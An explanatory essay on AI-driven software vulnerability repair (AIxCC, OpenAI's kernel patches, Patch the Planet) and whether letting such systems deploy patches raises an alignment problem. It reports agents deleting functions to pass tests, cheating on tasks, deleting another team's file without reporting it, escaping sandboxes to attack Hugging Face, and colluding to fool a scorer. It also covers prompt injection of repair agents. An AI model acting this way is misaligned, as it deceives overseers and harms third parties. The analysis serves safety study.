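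In the expert review by Zhang and colleagues, judging the 53 to 57 patches from each agent took about one person-week. At that rate, 948 patches would take 17 or 18 person-weeks, and kernel code is harder to review than most. OpenAI's run and analysis took ten days. A large team could have reviewed every patch carefully in that time, but the reviewers may instead have worked faster and less thoroughly than Zhang's team did.

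At the end of the ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing 299. At least 545 had reached none of these stages. Only about 6% of the flaws had been fixed in the kernel at that point, although Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" nearly 1,000.

The 61 fixes include some that kernel developers made independently, so not all of them were successes for OpenAI's patches. The figures also don't separate patches that maintainers accepted unchanged from those they edited, replaced or rejected, so they don't give an acceptance rate. The share is low partly because the reports were so new, and 61 fixes in ten days is fast.

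There were good reasons to read the patches before accepting them. About one in five passing patches from the best agents of early 2026 was wrong. At that rate, accepting the whole batch would have put about 190 wrong patches in the kernel. OpenAI's model was newer and the flaws were different, so the true number could be much lower or higher. Many computers install kernel updates automatically, so the last person to judge a patch may be a maintainer or someone who packages Linux for users.

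### The shortage of reviewers

The kernel's maintainers were already short of time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that they described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" by flaws found with AI. OpenAI's single run confirmed nearly half as many flaws as the 2,000 in that headline, all of one kind. *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes a volunteer who gave up reviewing because there were too many poor AI-written patches and too few people to read them.

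Machine-written fixes also relieve some of this pressure. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that in November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, drew attention to the many AI-assisted fixes in a test version of the next kernel. AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by other software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. When a report comes with a usable fix, the maintainer doesn't have to write one but still has to read it.

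Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the kernel project has also begun using AI from Meta in code reviews and has stopped requiring contributors to label AI-assisted code. Dropping the requirement will make it harder to track how often AI-written patches later prove wrong.

AI reviewers can also add to a maintainer's work. Phillip Lougher, who maintains the kernel's compressed file system SquashFS, prepared 23 patches after a growing number of AI-generated reports about its code. Only 4 addressed problems that AI had found, and the rest came from Lougher's own analysis and testing. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel maintainer, then had the model Claude Fable review the patches. It found an error, for which Morton wrote a fix, but he thought most of its other remarks could be ignored.

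According to OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026), Lougher replied that the constant fault-finding had become exhausting and that AI reviews could contradict one another. Lougher had added a check on block sizes because one AI review service recommended it, and Claude then flagged the check as a problem. Lougher was close to giving up SquashFS. The AI review caught an error that people had missed, but someone who understood the code still had to decide which of its comments mattered.

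### Patch the Planet

In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits, the AIxCC runner-up, started Patch the Planet, a program to reduce this burden. Security engineers use OpenAI's models to search a project for flaws, check what the models find, and work with its maintainers on repairs.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) confirms the widely quoted figures for the first week. The engineers proposed 64 changes across 19 projects, including curl and Python, and maintainers had merged 37 of them. The engineers also filed 51 public reports of problems, and the projects had closed 19 of these with a fix. These counts leave out most of what the engineers reported privately.

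According to OpenAI, Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before a maintainer saw it, because the models still produced many false alarms. The maintainers then decided which patches to use. Trail of Bits found that without guidance, the models tended to rate every flaw as critical. The security documentation of pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, provided such guidance and sharply reduced false alarms there.

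The 37 merges out of 64 don't measure how often automated security repair succeeds. Many of the changes added tests, scanning tools or new features, and Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been bug fixes. Engineers also shaped the work throughout, and a change that wasn't merged within a week hasn't necessarily been rejected.

Maintainers sometimes wrote the repairs themselves. When the engineers privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python networking library, its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. This suggests that human approval can be quick when a project receives eight reports that someone has already checked, but the kernel's maintainers faced hundreds of reports.

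The work was divided the same way in a more dangerous case in PHP, which many websites run on. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, but PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes and the release, according to OpenAI's October update, *Patch the Planet* (also the title of the June announcement). Another company, Wiz, had independently found the same flaw and a second one. An attacker might have found them too, which is the main argument against delaying the fix for a confirmed flaw.

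By early November many flaws were waiting. The totals below come from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, which covers 72 codebases.

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed and reported, no patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, awaiting the maintainers | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Maintainers had merged 70% of the 679 patches, a higher share than in the first week. The merged and waiting patches add up to 679, so the total includes no rejected patches. Maintainers may have rejected none, but it seems more likely that Trail of Bits leaves rejected patches out of these totals. The 70% is only the share merged so far, so it doesn't show how many patches maintainers considered good enough.

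The totals also don't show how many patches the maintainers changed. One maintainer wrote that the patches "only needed minor tweaks on our side", which suggests that at least some needed editing. The comments are overwhelmingly favorable, but Trail of Bits chose which ones to publish.

Two thirds of the confirmed issues had no patch at all. The program had merged 472 fixes in about 20 weeks, or roughly 24 a week. At that rate, fixing the other 1,376 would take more than a year, even if no new issues were found. The rate may well rise because the program was growing, but models were also finding flaws faster.

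Trail of Bits concluded after the first week that finding bugs had become the easy part, and that most of the effort now went into confirming a flaw, judging its severity and writing a patch that a maintainer would accept. The company has since released tools that let engineers hand some of this work to agents. One develops patches, and another checks whether a patch has broken something else.

### What became of the AIxCC systems

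The AIxCC finalists' systems were meant to help with this work. DARPA released the code of four of them on the day of the results, and the other three followed. But most of the systems were very hard for anyone else to run, because they depended on cloud setups that were built for the contest and no longer exist.

OSS-CRS, a project that grew out of the contest, is meant to solve this. It lets people run parts of the finalists' systems on their own machines, combine parts from different teams and set a limit on spending. Its developers have adapted components from all seven systems. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, took in the project in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

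In early results, the developers used a version of Atlantis to find previously unknown bugs in widely used open-source projects, with 7 bugs in six projects by one of their counts and 10 in eight by another. These are discoveries rather than accepted repairs, and there are far fewer of them than Patch the Planet reported. By 2026, general-purpose agents had also overtaken the contest systems at writing patches, so the fuzzing and testing tools around the language models may be the most useful parts of those systems to preserve.

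DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, offered an additional $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. The offer is evidence that the agencies wanted the technology used after the contest, but it doesn't show how much infrastructure the systems now protect.

There is little evidence of how maintainers responded to the patches the systems wrote for real flaws during the final. A PDFBox fix matched Atlantis's patch, but the maintainers may have written it themselves.

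### Who puts a patch into service

Zhang and colleagues explain that AIxCC's organizers modeled the final on ordinary software development, in which an event such as a new release or a proposed change triggers each task. That format was a fairly good guide to how people would use automated repair a year later, and a better one than CGC.

| | Software | Who wrote the patches | Who decided whether to use them |
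|---|---|---|---|
| CGC final, 2016 | 82 small contest programs | Machines | The same machines |
| AIxCC final, 2025 | Copies of 24 open-source projects | Machines | Nobody, since the patches only went to a grader |
| OpenAI's kernel run, 2026 | The Linux kernel | Machines | OpenAI's reviewers, then kernel maintainers |
| Patch the Planet, 2026 | 72 open-source codebases | Engineers using models, and sometimes maintainers | The projects' maintainers |

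The software being repaired is far larger and more important than in 2016, and the models are far stronger, but none of the 2026 efforts let a machine deploy its own patch. The people who approve patches do now rely on machines for more of the earlier work. In the kernel run, agents decided which 7% of the code to examine, which suspected flaws to pursue and how to repair each flaw. A reviewer who reads only the resulting patch cannot see what the agents missed in the other 93%.

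Expert approval does not guarantee that a patch is correct. The kernel developers' first fix for Copy Fail was faulty, even before OpenAI's 948 reports arrived. If the number of proposed patches keeps growing faster than the number of people able to judge them, maintainers will have to leave confirmed flaws open longer or check patches less before approving them.

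## How much the machines decided for themselves, and whether that creates an alignment problem

Maintainers who can't review every machine-written patch could let the system install its patches without review, but they would give up the last decision people still make. Whether that would be reasonable depends on how often the patches are wrong and whether the system would use its new authority as its operators intended. The second concern is a case of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people want instead of something that resembles it.

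### Who made each decision

The table breaks repair into six decisions and shows what determined each one in Mayhem, the 2016 winner, and in the top three systems of 2025. A rule is a fixed test or procedure the builders wrote in advance. A calculation is a comparison of numbers the system worked out for the particular case.

| Decision | Mayhem | Buttercup | Atlantis | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
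| Where to look for flaws | Calculation | Calculation and language model | Calculation and language model | Language model and calculation |
| Whether a flaw is real | Rule | Rule | Rule | Language model, then rule if there was a proof |
| How to fix it | Rule | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| Whether the fix is good enough | Calculation | Rule | Rule | Rule |
| Whether to put it into service | Calculation | Not part of the contest | Not part of the contest | Not part of the contest |
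| What to aim for | People | People | People | People |

Mayhem's builders could not plan its search in detail because, as Brumley explains, they did not know whether DARPA would send 10 programs or 1,000. So they built Mayhem to shift computing power toward the programs where it would matter most, such as those in which it kept finding bugs. Buttercup and Atlantis also used measurements from fuzzing, but their language models could choose targets too. Buttercup's proof-writing agent started without a list of suspected flaws and had to pick what to attack as it went.

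All four systems tested a proof by running it. The result is hard to fake, but the rule for judging it can be too crude. One planted flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organizers ran each proof 100 times by default, but Zhang and colleagues found that systems that ran it only once discarded valid proofs.

RoboDuck could submit a patch without a proof, so it could also act on a language model's judgment that a flaw was real. The organizers' 13 warnings give some evidence of how reliable such judgments were in 2025. BugBuster and Artiphishell relied mainly on a language model to judge the warnings, and got 10 and 9 of them right. A system that accepted every warning would have got 8 right. The sample is small, and RoboDuck judged its own suspected flaws differently, but the result is weak support for trusting a model's judgment alone.

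The two contests differ most in how the systems fixed flaws. DARPA's 2014 rules contrasted existing defenses, which apply knowledge worked out by human analysts, with an autonomous defense that would create its own knowledge. Mayhem met that standard about halfway, because it discovered flaws on its own but repaired them with protections its builders had chosen. The 2025 models wrote new repairs instead of applying ones that people had prepared.

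People set the aims in every case. DARPA wrote the scoring formulas, and the builders turned them into thresholds, budgets and prompts. The 2025 systems were also influenced by their language models' habits, which came from the model companies' training and which neither DARPA nor the builders controlled.

The 2016 machines had full authority to install patches of a few set kinds, while the 2025 systems could write almost any change to a program but could not install it. Neither contest tested a system that could write almost any change and also install it. Restricting the kinds of patches had limited the possible damage in 2016. A bad Mayhem patch might slow or break a service, but it contained only the kinds of code that Mayhem's builders had provided for. A language model's patch can contain any code, and once installed it runs with all of the program's access to files and networks.

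### Three explanations for the same bad patch

Suppose a system repairs the nickname program by enlarging the space from 64 bytes to 128, which stops the known attack but leaves the flaw. At least three explanations are possible.

One is inability. The system failed to work out that a longer nickname would cause the same overflow.

Another alignment problem is that a system may pursue a flawed score. The system could have written the missing length check, but the larger space was enough to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

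The last is a conflict of aims. The system left the flaw in place because that served some goal its operators do not share.

Inability, a flawed score and a conflict of aims can all produce the same patch with the same grade, but they need different remedies. A more capable model would help if the problem is inability, and a better check would help if the score is flawed. Greater capability could make a conflict of aims worse, because the system would be better at hiding it.

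An experimenter can partly tell the explanations apart by making the test stricter. If a new test sends a 200-byte nickname and the system responds by adding the length check, it could probably have done so all along. That makes inability unlikely but doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because a system with hidden aims would also write the good patch when nothing else could pass.

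### What the contests could have revealed

Both contests revealed plenty of inability, although they often could not separate a weak method from a breakdown in the machinery around it.

The competitions also revealed flaws in scoring, but it was mostly people who exploited them. DARPA wrote in 2014 that a successful system would "mitigate all vulnerabilities" in its software without degrading it. Under the scoring that DARPA later adopted, Mayhem won after patching 10 of 82 services. That outcome is defensible, because downtime does real harm. The decoy flaws in Rubeus's patches are harder to defend, since they earned points for security while the real flaws remained. But both teams had studied the rules and chosen these strategies, and their machines carried them out. The 2016 final therefore provides little evidence about whether a machine would find such a loophole itself.

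The agents that deleted whole functions during Atlantis's development come closer to showing an alignment problem. Nobody had told them to do this, and the deletions often passed the tests. This may have been reward hacking, but the agents may also have misunderstood the functions they deleted.

The contests were very unlikely to reveal whether a system's aims conflicted with those of its builders. The back doors in Mechanical Phish's patches were its builders' idea, but a model could have written one that was equally hard to detect. In 2025 reviewers also assessed the patches, so they might have noticed a clumsy back door. They would have been much less likely to notice a patch that deliberately left a subtle part of the flaw in place, because an honest mistake would look the same. There is no evidence that any contest system had conflicting aims, but for these reasons that is only weak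 reassurance.

Zhang and colleagues write that AIxCC's monitoring data was used mainly to follow the systems live and score them, and was poorly suited to explaining afterwards why a system had acted as it did. They recommend that future organizers record intermediate results, the steps behind each decision and the state of the system's environment. Mayhem's engineers had even less data. One of them told Vamosi that they had no real motivation to keep many logs for an event that would happen only once.

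DARPA also tested autonomy by preventing operators from intervening. When Mayhem stalled, its team could only watch. The restriction was fair in a contest, but it meant the final produced no evidence on whether people could stop or correct such a machine in time. Ned, another Mayhem engineer, pointed out that outside a contest a team would introduce the system slowly, test it on real traffic and fix such a fault when it appeared.

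### How often agents cheat on tasks

In newer tests, the safety company Gray Swan directly measures how often AI agents cheat when ordinary tasks give them an opportunity, which the contests could not measure. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the results over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

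| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Deleting that file is much like patching a crash by removing a feature someone needs.

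The exact percentages are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Still, the gap between about 1% and more than 60% is far too large to be noise, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. The argument has some support. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

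The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking exercises, which are closer to the work of a cyber reasoning system. Models had to break into simulated targets while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a computer that was not the target. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than weaker ones.

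One exercise was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly, but the model kept trying. It wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. A repair agent is in a similar position when it cannot fix a flaw and can report success only by passing the tests.

When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half of the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI does not assume that they meant to deceive anyone, since some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. Still, if a model's own account is unreliable, more detailed logs from AIxCC would have shown what the systems did but not necessarily why.

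A good result on everyday tasks may not carry over to security work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, told only to complete a cybersecurity test, attacked simulated targets outside the test's limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions. This does not contradict Gray Swan's results, because the model that did best on Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a later version. Given both results, a buyer of a repair system should want to see how often it cheats on repair tasks.

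Similar behavior has already caused trouble outside simulations. Faisal reports that in July, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. In August, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* described UK tests in which agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized actions online.

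In the Hugging Face attack, the agents seem to have used extreme means to pursue a flawed score. They were apparently trying to earn the points their operators had told them to earn, rather than acting on an aim of their own, though this distinction makes little difference to the company they attacked.

Monitoring still works against behavior like this. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and 5 in which the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all, provided someone kept the logs and checked them.

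For the best models, ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger problem than cheating now. If one patch in five were wrong, a batch the size of OpenAI's kernel run would contain about 190 wrong patches. At Gray Swan's rates, the same batch would contain about 8 cases of cheating for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 39 for Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody has shown that these rates apply to patching, and some of the wrong patches may themselves be cheats. A few cases of cheating could also do more harm than many ordinary mistakes if they are harder to find.

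### The case for letting a machine install its patches

There is far more software than people can check. Brumley noted in 2018 that a new app appeared in the Google and Apple stores every 13 seconds, and concluded that human effort alone does not scale. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, called insecure software a problem "beyond human scale" in *AIxCC* (2025), the agency's podcast episode about the contest.

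Vamosi also asks how people can stay involved when a machine makes decisions in milliseconds. This concern is persuasive for blocking an attack in progress but much less so for patches. If a flaw survives ten months on average, as in the estimate DARPA cited in 2016, an hour of human review adds almost nothing to the delay. The main difficulty is that too few people are available to review each patch.

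Supporters of delegation can point to three safeguards, all of which the contest systems used in some form.

Theori compares an agent's work to a maze where any step could be a wrong turn, so it split RoboDuck's large jobs into small ones and gave each agent only the tools it needed. An agent with free access to commands might have searched the whole Linux kernel for "main" and received 9 megabytes of text. Trail of Bits says such constraints are meant to keep the AI from wandering.

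Narrow tools limit what an agent can do while it works, but only if the limits hold, and the agents' isolation failed in the July attack. Even limits that hold do not restrict what a patch can do later, and the patching agent's whole task is to write code that someone will run. A builder can reduce this risk by restricting a patch to one function or a few lines, but the agent then cannot fix flaws that need changes in several places.

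In the 2025 systems, a patch had to pass fixed tests, and the model could not override a failure. This is better than asking the model whether its patch worked, but it depends on the quality of the tests. In the laboratory studies, many wrong patches passed their tests.

If a patch causes trouble, the operator can restore the old program. Mechanical Phish did this for 17 patches in 2016 without human help. But restoring the program also restores the flaw, and it can't recover a secret an attacker has already stolen. Some services can't tolerate even a short failure. Jennifer Roberts, who directs an office at the health agency ARPA-H, said in DARPA's podcast that a cyberattack that delays patient care by a few minutes can have drastic consequences. A bad patch that causes the same delay can have the same consequences.

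The best answer to that objection is to install each patch on a few machines and watch them before installing it more widely, as Ned's team would have done with Mayhem. This is a good way to catch a patch that crashes or slows a program, because someone or something will notice. It helps very little with a patch that leaves part of the flaw in place, because the program runs normally until an attacker tries to exploit what remains.

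### How delegation could bring the alignment problem back

Operators want software that is secure and still does its job, but they can test only proxies for this, such as whether known attacks fail and known functions work. A system optimized hard enough to pass these tests will sometimes produce software that passes but is still insecure or broken, even without any intent to cheat.

A calculation shows how. Take a hard flaw, and suppose that each attempt at a patch has a 5% chance of being correct, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the tests, and an 85% chance of failing them. These numbers are invented for the example. With one attempt, the system usually reports that it has no patch. If it may try up to ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it ends with a passing patch is

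1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

Retrying has raised the chance of a correct patch from 5% to about 27%, but it has also raised the chance of a wrong patch that passes from 10% to about 54%. The operator sees the success rate rise from 15% to 80% and cannot tell that two thirds of the successes are wrong patches, many of which would have been visible failures without retrying.

Agents may also look for shortcuts more actively when they learn that only the tests count. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Under the rule that the project would accept anything that passed the visible tests, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

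After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so rejection did not stop cheating from spreading. This could matter for repair, because all seven AIxCC systems gave their models feedback on failed patches. An agent needs that feedback to correct its work, but seeing a rejected patch that merely hid the crash might also lead it to hide the crash again. The effect could be smaller in a repair system, because Vaid's agents copied one another rather than their own earlier attempts.

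Supporters of delegation can reply that all this is a reason for better tests. Operators can keep some tests secret, as DARPA did in 2025 when it graded patches against rival teams' proofs. They can also test for cheating directly. Efroni adapted a set of command-line and coding tasks so that each contains a shortcut, and a program can detect when an agent takes it. The same method could work for repair, and it would let operators measure how often an agent cheats before giving it any authority. It would be less informative about shortcuts that nobody had thought to plant.

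#### Opponents who mislead the defender

Cyber defense involves an opponent, unlike most uses of AI agents. The 2016 teams tried to mislead rival machines with harmless crashes, decoy flaws and code that jammed analysis tools. In 2025 teams were not allowed to attack each other, so the contest did not test how language models would perform against an opponent. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future contest in which systems attack each other's patches.

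Unlike the 2016 machines, language models are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which they follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material they read. A repair agent reads source code comments and reports from strangers, and an attacker could write either.

An operator who chose a model only for its low cheating rate could end up with one that is easier to mislead. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to hidden instructions on Gray Swan's test, although they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

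Misleading information can cause a repair agent to fail even when nobody planted it. The web server library Mongoose combines its source code into one large file, but markers in that file make crash reports point to other files. In the laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, agents patched the files named in the report instead of the combined one. An attacker who understood how repair agents work could add similar markers on purpose.

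Fixed checks offer some protection against hidden instructions, which might lead a model to judge its patch good but cannot make a failing program pass a test that the model does not control. The protection is weakest when the attacker wants the model to add a new flaw or leave an old one in place, since the tests may not cover either. In that case, the conflicting aim comes from the attacker rather than the model.

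#### Two suppliers for seven systems

The seven finalists in 2025 looked very different, but about 94% of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The other 6% went to Google's Gemini and xAI. RoboDuck's proof-writing agent used two versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o3, according to Theori.

The rules did not require teams to depend on a few suppliers' models. Zhang and colleagues explain that adapting an open model, which anyone can download and modify, was costly and uncertain, while prompting a leading commercial model was predictable. Two teams trained open models for the contest, but only one used its model in the final. Companies that build repair systems face a similar choice, so their products may also depend on a few suppliers.

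If those models share blind spots, having one check another's work is less valuable than it looks. Suppose 20 of 100 passing patches are wrong and a second model reviews them all. If it catches three quarters of the errors, 5 wrong patches get through. But if the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind 10 of the errors, it misses all 10 of those and a quarter of the rest, so on average 12.5 get through, two and a half times as many.

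A conflict of aims would be worse than a shared misunderstanding. If training had given a model an aim that conflicted with those of its users, every system built on that model might have it, including the one meant to review the patches. The contests gave no evidence that this happened, but they would not have ruled it out.

The strongest objection to this argument is that spending shares don't directly measure shared errors. Models from the same company can fail in different ways, and training on similar code can lead models from different companies to fail in the same way. The agents in Team Atlanta's review often failed on the same flaws, but those flaws may have been hard. Choosing among the agents' patches helped, so their errors can't have been identical.

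Operators could measure the overlap by giving the same flaws to pairs of models from the same supplier and from different suppliers, then comparing how often both models in a pair made the same mistake on flaws of similar difficulty. If models from different suppliers shared mistakes much less often, it would be worth paying for a reviewer from another company. The independent check would have to come from tests or people if they shared mistakes just as often.
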